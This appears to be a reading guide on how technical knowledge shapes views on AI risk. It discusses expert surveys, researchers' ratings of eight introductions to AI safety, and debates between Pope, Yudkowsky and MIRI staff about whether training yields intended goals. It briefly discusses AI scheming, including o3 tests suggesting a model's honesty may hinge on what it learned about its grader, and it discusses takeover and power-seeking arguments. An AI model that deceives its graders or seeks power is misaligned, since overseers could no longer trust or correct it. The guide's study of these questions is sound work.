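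A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so Hinton's odds are at least 11 times LeCun's. A course on neural networks can't account for so large a difference between people who could each have taught it. They must disagree about something else, such as how quickly AI will advance or whether people would notice a dangerous system in time. Three people are too few to show whether technical knowledge changes how much people worry on average, but they do show that people with a lot of it can still disagree widely.

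Other sceptics with technical training often make arguments that don't depend on knowing machine learning. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, says an AI system that tried to wipe out humanity with an engineered virus would probably fail, because making a virus depends on getting the order, the temperature and every part right. He is drawing on microbiology, in which he also has a doctorate. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes an objection that doesn't require machine learning knowledge either, which is that people who predict extinction don't make claims that anyone could prove or disprove.

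Where people work may affect their views as much as what they know. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their view seriously. But they also chose to work for companies whose plans assume very rapid progress, and some may have believed in it before they were hired.

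Several people who have worked at AI laboratories think the risk of extinction is high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former laboratory employees. Neel Nanda, who recommends that future researchers spend a month on the basics, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Knowing large models well therefore doesn't always reassure people, though we can't tell from these interviews how common such views are, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that the group isn't representative.

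People who know the safety literature also disagree about the risk from AI, even if Field is right that unfamiliarity with it explains some scepticism. Between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 specialists, all of whom already took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Several thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made the group less pessimistic.

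### Tested knowledge among the public

Studies of the general public have an advantage over surveys of experts because they include people with very different levels of knowledge. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. Their explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, so these people feel more awe when it does something that seems to require a human mind.

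This fits a survey of AI researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025). The researchers who ran it thought their results supported the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, which suggests that learning how the technology works might make people cooler towards it. But a person can be reluctant to use a chatbot because it makes mistakes, and think an AI takeover is absurd for the same reason. Tully, Longoni and Appel mainly studied whether people want to use AI, and they found that differences in how much people feared its effect on humanity didn't explain their result.

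Comparisons between experts and the public show the opposite. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. This is compatible with the finding by Tully and her colleagues that consumers who know more about AI are less receptive to it, because Pew compared the public with people who work on AI, whose careers usually depend on its being useful.

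Experts can be less worried than everyone else even if their studies changed nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 students have not yet studied machine learning, and half of them are worried about AI. Of the unworried students, 30% go into the field, but only 10% of the worried students do, because the others would rather not contribute to it. The field then has 150 unworried people and 50 worried ones, so 25% of its members are worried. Among the other 800 students, 450 are worried, or 56%. In a survey, the people who know machine learning would be less than half as likely to be worried, even though learning it had no effect on anyone's views. If worried students were instead the ones more likely to enter the field, because they wanted to make AI safe, the same survey would make it look as if learning machine learning causes worry.

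### Testing the order of study

None of these studies shows whether people should learn about neural networks or the risk arguments first. Even a strong correlation between knowledge and worry among experts wouldn't show this, because almost all of them now know both subjects to some extent and the surveys didn't ask which they learned about first. Asking would help only a little, because people who learned about the risk arguments first often went looking for them, so they already differed from the others.

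A course could find out by assigning the order at random. One group of newcomers would spend the first half on how networks learn and the second on the risk arguments, and the other group would do the same material in reverse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

16 / d²

people, where d is the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations. In Field's survey the standard deviation for most statements was about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. A difference of 0.3 points therefore gives a d of 0.25, and each group needs 256 people. That is a lot for a student reading group, but probably manageable for an organisation as large as BlueDot Impact.

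The organisers would have to include dropouts in the results, since many people dropped out of Woodside's programme. If more people drop out when the technical half comes first, those who remain will be unusually keen. A change in how worried participants are wouldn't show which order is better, because nobody knows how worried they ought to be. It would be more useful to give participants a flawed argument for catastrophe and an equally flawed argument against it, and count how many find the mistake in each.

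## Which introductions to AI risk practitioners trust, and why they disagree

People who work on AI recommend very different introductions to its risks. Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI are popular in the effective altruism movement, which has drawn many people into AI safety. But when a group of machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions, they gave those two the lowest ratings. Practitioners also accuse each other of misdescribing how training works, and a newcomer can learn a lot from how those arguments went.

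### Eight introductions rated by researchers

Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers earlier in 2022, ran the comparison with Collin Burns. They describe it in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They picked authors at random from three major machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them went through all eight introductions. Each scored every introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

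Besides the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, the list included ones by Steinhardt, Stuart Russell, the language researcher Sam Bowman, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It also included a talk by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and one by Gates about the interviews. Gates and Burns kept everything short. Participants watched 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith instead of reading his long report, and they could skip the part of Cotra's essay that explains deep learning.

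| Overall place | Introduction | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), introduction and three posts | 2 |
| 2 | Gates, talk on what researchers think about AI (2022) | 6 |
| 3 | Bowman, essay asking language researchers to engage with AI safety (2022) | 1 |
| 4 | Schulman, answers to frequent arguments about alignment (2021) | 7 |
| 5 | Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) | 1 |
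| 6 | Christiano, talk on current alignment research (2019) | 5 |
| 7 | Cotra, essay on alignment and deep learning (2021) | 4 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI (2021) | 3 |

Steinhardt came first on all three questions, and Carlsmith came last or tied for last on each. In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and asked for realism and empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Gates and Burns think highly of the three lowest-ranked introductions, but concluded that machine-learning researchers need more material from people in their own field.

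Steinhardt's win is surprising given the complaint about philosophy, because he argues that machine-learning researchers underrate philosophical thought experiments. Participants may have accepted this from him because he is a colleague, or because he starts from surprises in real systems. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much the ratings show

Everyone went through the introductions in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of an introduction from that of its position. The three least popular came one after another, and a participant irritated by Carlsmith's talk might have marked down Cotra and Christiano as well. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gates's talk came straight after these three and ranked second.

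Participants also saw the authors' names. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that a well-known machine-learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that an author's reputation probably matters, but lacked the money and access to researchers to test this. The result for Gates's own talk deserves the least weight, because participants had exchanged emails with Gates and had not yet been paid. Gates said they seemed happy to criticise the talk anyway.

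The difference between first and second place is small. For how much participants liked them, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would appear by chance 29% of the time if the two were really equally popular. That calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, when the same people gave both. The standard error of the difference is really

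√(0.2² + 0.2² − 2r × 0.2 × 0.2)

where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0, this is 0.28, as the commenter assumed. If r is 0.5, it is 0.2, and the gap of 0.3 is still only one and a half standard errors. The correlation would have to be above 0.7 or so for the gap to pass the usual test of significance, which seems high for two such different pieces. The distance between the top and the bottom of the list is larger and harder to put down to chance.

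The commenters' main objection was that the favourites hardly argue for existential risk. One pointed out that an article on an unrelated topic could have won, since none of the three questions mentions AI risk. Steinhardt's four posts mostly leave the subject until the last one, and another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Gates's talk is a partial exception. It spends 48 minutes on alignment and the arguments for catastrophe and still did well. But Gates was reporting what other researchers had said about those arguments, and a listener can agree with such a report without accepting the arguments.

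Several readers wished that Gates and Burns had asked how much each introduction changed people's minds. The answers would have been informative, but they would have measured persuasion, and a bad argument can persuade. The same problem came up in the discussion when one commenter proposed starting researchers on uncontroversial ideas and letting them arrive at the alarming ones later. This frightened another commenter, because the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. The first replied that he would be glad for sceptics to treat him the same way.

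Later surveys don't fill the gap. Field wrote in 2025 that researchers still lacked data on which safety arguments experts find plausible. Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a casual survey of how the American public felt about short arguments for AI risk. Its respondents mostly can't check claims about training, so the survey is even less of a test of accuracy.

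### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In 2023 Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the parody of the counting argument, went through a podcast interview with Yudkowsky claim by claim. Pope put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%. His most useful objection is to Yudkowsky's comparison of training with evolution. Yudkowsky's example in the podcast is ice cream, which people love although it didn't exist while their tastes were evolving.

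Pope answers that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain and determines what the brain finds rewarding. Each brain learns from its own surroundings, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies. The genome is therefore like the code that runs a training process, and the connections in the brain are like a network's parameters. Gradient descent changes those parameters directly.

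The toy network with two parameters, w and b, shows why this matters. After training on an input of 2 with a target of 6, it gave 26.8 for an input of 10, which it hadn't seen before. A fresh copy trained on an input of 10 with a target of 14 ends at about w = 1.40 and b = 0.04, and gives 14 for that input. The second network's answer differs because it was trained on different data, not because it generalised badly. Pope thinks modern people are like the second network, because they grow up with ice cream and their brains reward them for eating it. Comparing them with their ancestors therefore reveals little about how one trained system behaves in new circumstances. He advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions, but admits that this is hard to avoid when developers use learned rewards they don't fully understand.

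In a long reply to Pope, Matthew Gray asked whether this meant that a perfect reward would produce a well-behaved AI. Developers can communicate what they want only through examples, and two rules can agree on every example but differ elsewhere. Another commenter made the same point about the future, arguing that a system never rewarded for some harmful action may still discover it once the world looks different from its training.

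Pope's distinction and Gray's reply both seem right to me. The first toy network already shows the problem without any facts about evolution. The comparison with evolution makes Yudkowsky's case more vivid but adds little evidence about how often training goes wrong. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a reply to a related essay by Pope, objects that few historical comparisons would meet his standard, because hardly any share an exact mechanism with AI. That may be true, but it is also a reason to be careful with them. Pope's related essay won first prize in a contest on AI risk, and another critic then complained that it misled readers about evolutionary history.

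Some of Pope's technical evidence is weaker than it sounds. He argues that the AI systems developers could realistically build are much more alike than the phrase "the space of possible minds" suggests. He cites researchers who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. A reader checked the paper and found that the researchers had put considerable work into choosing which 40 directions to adjust, so the result doesn't mean that any 40 would work. Gray added that even a space with 40 dimensions leaves plenty of room for minds unlike ours if human minds differ along only three of them.

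Another disagreement arose from the wording of Yudkowsky's claim that current systems don't get smarter as you run them. Pope took this to be about training and called it wrong. After Yudkowsky explained that he meant GPT-4 doesn't learn while people are using it, Pope revised his essay but still thought the argument failed, because developers could let a model keep learning in use and mostly choose not to. Anyone who read only the first version of the essay would have misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim.

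Yudkowsky replied that Pope's essay was long and asked for its strongest point. He also said that critics should address his written list of reasons for pessimism, not an unscripted podcast interview for a general audience. One reader found this infuriating after all of Pope's work. Checking the podcast is still fair, because many newcomers hear it and never read the list. Errors in the podcast make it a worse introduction, but they don't show whether the best version of Yudkowsky's case is wrong.

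Readers without a technical background had mixed experiences with the exchange. One worked through Pope's essay and posted a summary for others. A second wrote that Yudkowsky made sense in the abstract, but that they didn't understand enough to know whether the rebuttals did. In a later discussion, someone couldn't follow Pope's reasoning in the time they had, so they judged the two men by how carefully each had read the other.

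### The picture of the shapes

The other dispute took place in a 2025 LessWrong discussion of the announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter named Zack asked how MIRI would answer Christiano, who thinks animal breeding resembles training more closely than natural selection does. In his view, people bred for friendliness and obedience under careful supervision would probably turn out friendly and obedient.

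Sabien, the MIRI employee who had defended the book elsewhere, replied by comparing AI to tigers. A tiger's bright orange coat does not hinder its hunting, because its prey can barely distinguish orange from green. He argued that breeding and training shape only the traits being measured, and that an AI could develop its own equivalent of the orange coat in some respect that nobody thought to test. He then quoted an earlier essay of his that includes a picture. In it, a few coloured lines represent the tests that an AI has to pass. A plain black shape fits the lines, but several other black shapes, some very strange, fit them equally well.

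Zack objected that the picture leaves out inductive bias, which favours simple functions and so makes the strange shapes much less likely than the plain one. He agreed with the book that superintelligence is terrifying, and had given copies to two mathematics professors and donated $1,000 to MIRI. But he thought this was a bad argument for a true conclusion, like reasoning that squares are rectangles because both have four sides.

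Sabien accepted that training favors simple functions but didn't think this bias was strong enough to remove the problem. His colleague Joe had a better answer, which was that even if training reliably finds the simplest function that fits the data, developers may not know which data would make that function the one they want.

A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose the makers want a network that squares its input, and they train it on two examples, 0 → 0 and 1 → 1. The simplest rule that fits is to return the input unchanged, which gives 3 for an input of 3 where the makers wanted 9. If they add the example 2 → 4, that rule no longer fits, and squaring becomes the natural choice. The rule

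x² + 5x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also fits all three examples, and gives 39 for an input of 3. Zack's point is that training is unlikely to produce the rule that gives 39, and Joe's is that with two examples the makers get 3. They can fix it only if they know which example to add.

Zack thinks today's language models are fairly safe, though he never claimed that alignment was easy. His reasons are that people wrote most of what the models learn from and that developers can look at the data. He expects this to change as reinforcement learning takes over more of training and AI systems produce data faster than people can read it. Joe answered that the labs already plan to build superintelligence with those methods. By then, they disagreed much less about the danger than about how to explain it.

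Zack thinks the explanation matters because it affects what a treaty should restrict. The book's fourth chapter suggests that an AI's preferences might differ each time its makers ran the same training. Against this, he cites experiments in which a continuous path of low-loss settings connected separately trained networks, and others in which one network could use another's internal representations without further training. These experiments are good evidence that some results of training are repeatable, but they measure losses and representations, so it is less clear that the evidence extends to preferences.

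He also told Joe that anyone devoting their life to banning a technology should read a standard textbook about it, and named Prince's and the Bishops'. Joe had tried some machine-learning programming and had led BlueDot discussion groups, and he thought further study would take time away from persuading policymakers. Persuading policymakers could well be the right use of the next month for someone with Joe's job. But without further study, MIRI's readers depend on other people to notice when a picture leaves out something as basic as inductive bias.

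### Introductions by sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University wrote one of the most widely read sceptical introductions, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades because organisations had to reorganise their work around them. They expect people to remain in control throughout. A large survey of AI researchers uses their word "normal" to describe how those researchers see the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), is largely about products that don't do what their sellers promise, such as software for predicting who will commit a crime. It is a useful guide to those products, but their failures are little evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

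On catastrophe, the 2025 essay argues that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is a good answer to the old story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips. Scheming is a harder case, because a schemer would do the small jobs well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They may be right, but the tests of o3 give some reason for doubt. A model whose honesty depends on what it has learned about its grader could pass many trials on small jobs and behave differently on a large one.

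Scott Alexander disputed the essay a few months later, arguing that professionals were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve. He writes with the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically within a few years. Later in 2025, people from both sides published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon, and that alignment was unsolved. So a large part of their disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and when. A newcomer who has read only Narayanan and Kapoor could easily think they disagreed about whether alignment is a real problem.

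Grace's essay, the source of the basic case at the start of this reference, is also a sceptical introduction of a kind. Unusually, it states the argument in a form its supporters would recognise before looking for gaps. That is a considerable advantage for a reader with time for only one critical text, although its account of AI systems dates from 2022.

### Criteria that pull against each other

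Practitioners judge introductions by several standards, and a text that does well on one often does badly on another. The researchers in Gates and Burns's study wanted evidence, but the main question concerns systems that nobody has built. An author who sticks to evidence may therefore say little about that question, and taking on the hardest version of the argument requires speculation at some point. This may partly explain why Steinhardt came first and Carlsmith last.

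An accurate account of training can be harder to read. Sabien's picture takes a minute to understand but leaves out inductive bias, which Pope's essay covers, though the essay takes an afternoon and requires some background. An explanation could be both accurate and easy to read if it added one sentence to Sabien's picture, saying that training favours some shapes over others and that nobody knows whether it favours the intended one.

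Readers who can't check the details can use an author's standing as a quick guide, but it is unreliable when experts disagree. Carlsmith is a philosopher and has trained fewer networks than Schulman or Bowman, yet his account of scheming contains most of the objections that his critics later raised. A reader who judged him only by his profession would miss this. An author's standing is a better guide to narrow claims, such as what a loss function does, than to the probability of catastrophe.

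How recent an introduction is matters for facts about how developers train models, but it matters less for reasoning. Russell's 2014 piece predates the transformer, and the participants still preferred it to three later ones. Turner's criticism of *Superintelligence* is more serious, because he thinks Bostrom's mistake about reward affects the argument itself. An outdated claim matters more when the conclusion depends on it than when it only illustrates the conclusion.

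### Checks for any introduction

A newcomer can apply these checks to alarming and reassuring introductions alike:

1. Find the claim about what training will produce, and the reason given for it. A count of possibilities or a comparison with evolution needs an account of how training selects among them.
2. Note what kind of system the author has in mind. An argument about a chatbot with light RLHF may not apply to an agent that developers trained on long tasks.
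3. Try the same reasoning on a case with a known answer. Counting functions, for example, predicts that networks can't learn addition.
4. Look for a critic who shares the author's conclusion, as Zack did, and read the author's reply and any later corrections.
5. Decide whether the author has shown that something could happen or that it probably will.
6. Imagine a different name at the top, and see whether the argument still seems as strong or as weak.

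These checks don't reproduce the researchers' ranking. Steinhardt's posts do well on the third check because he can point to abilities that appeared in real models as they grew. On the fifth, they show that more surprises are likely, but not whether those surprises would be catastrophic. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, the basis of the talk that ranked last, breaks the argument into steps and gives a probability for each, so readers can see where they disagree.
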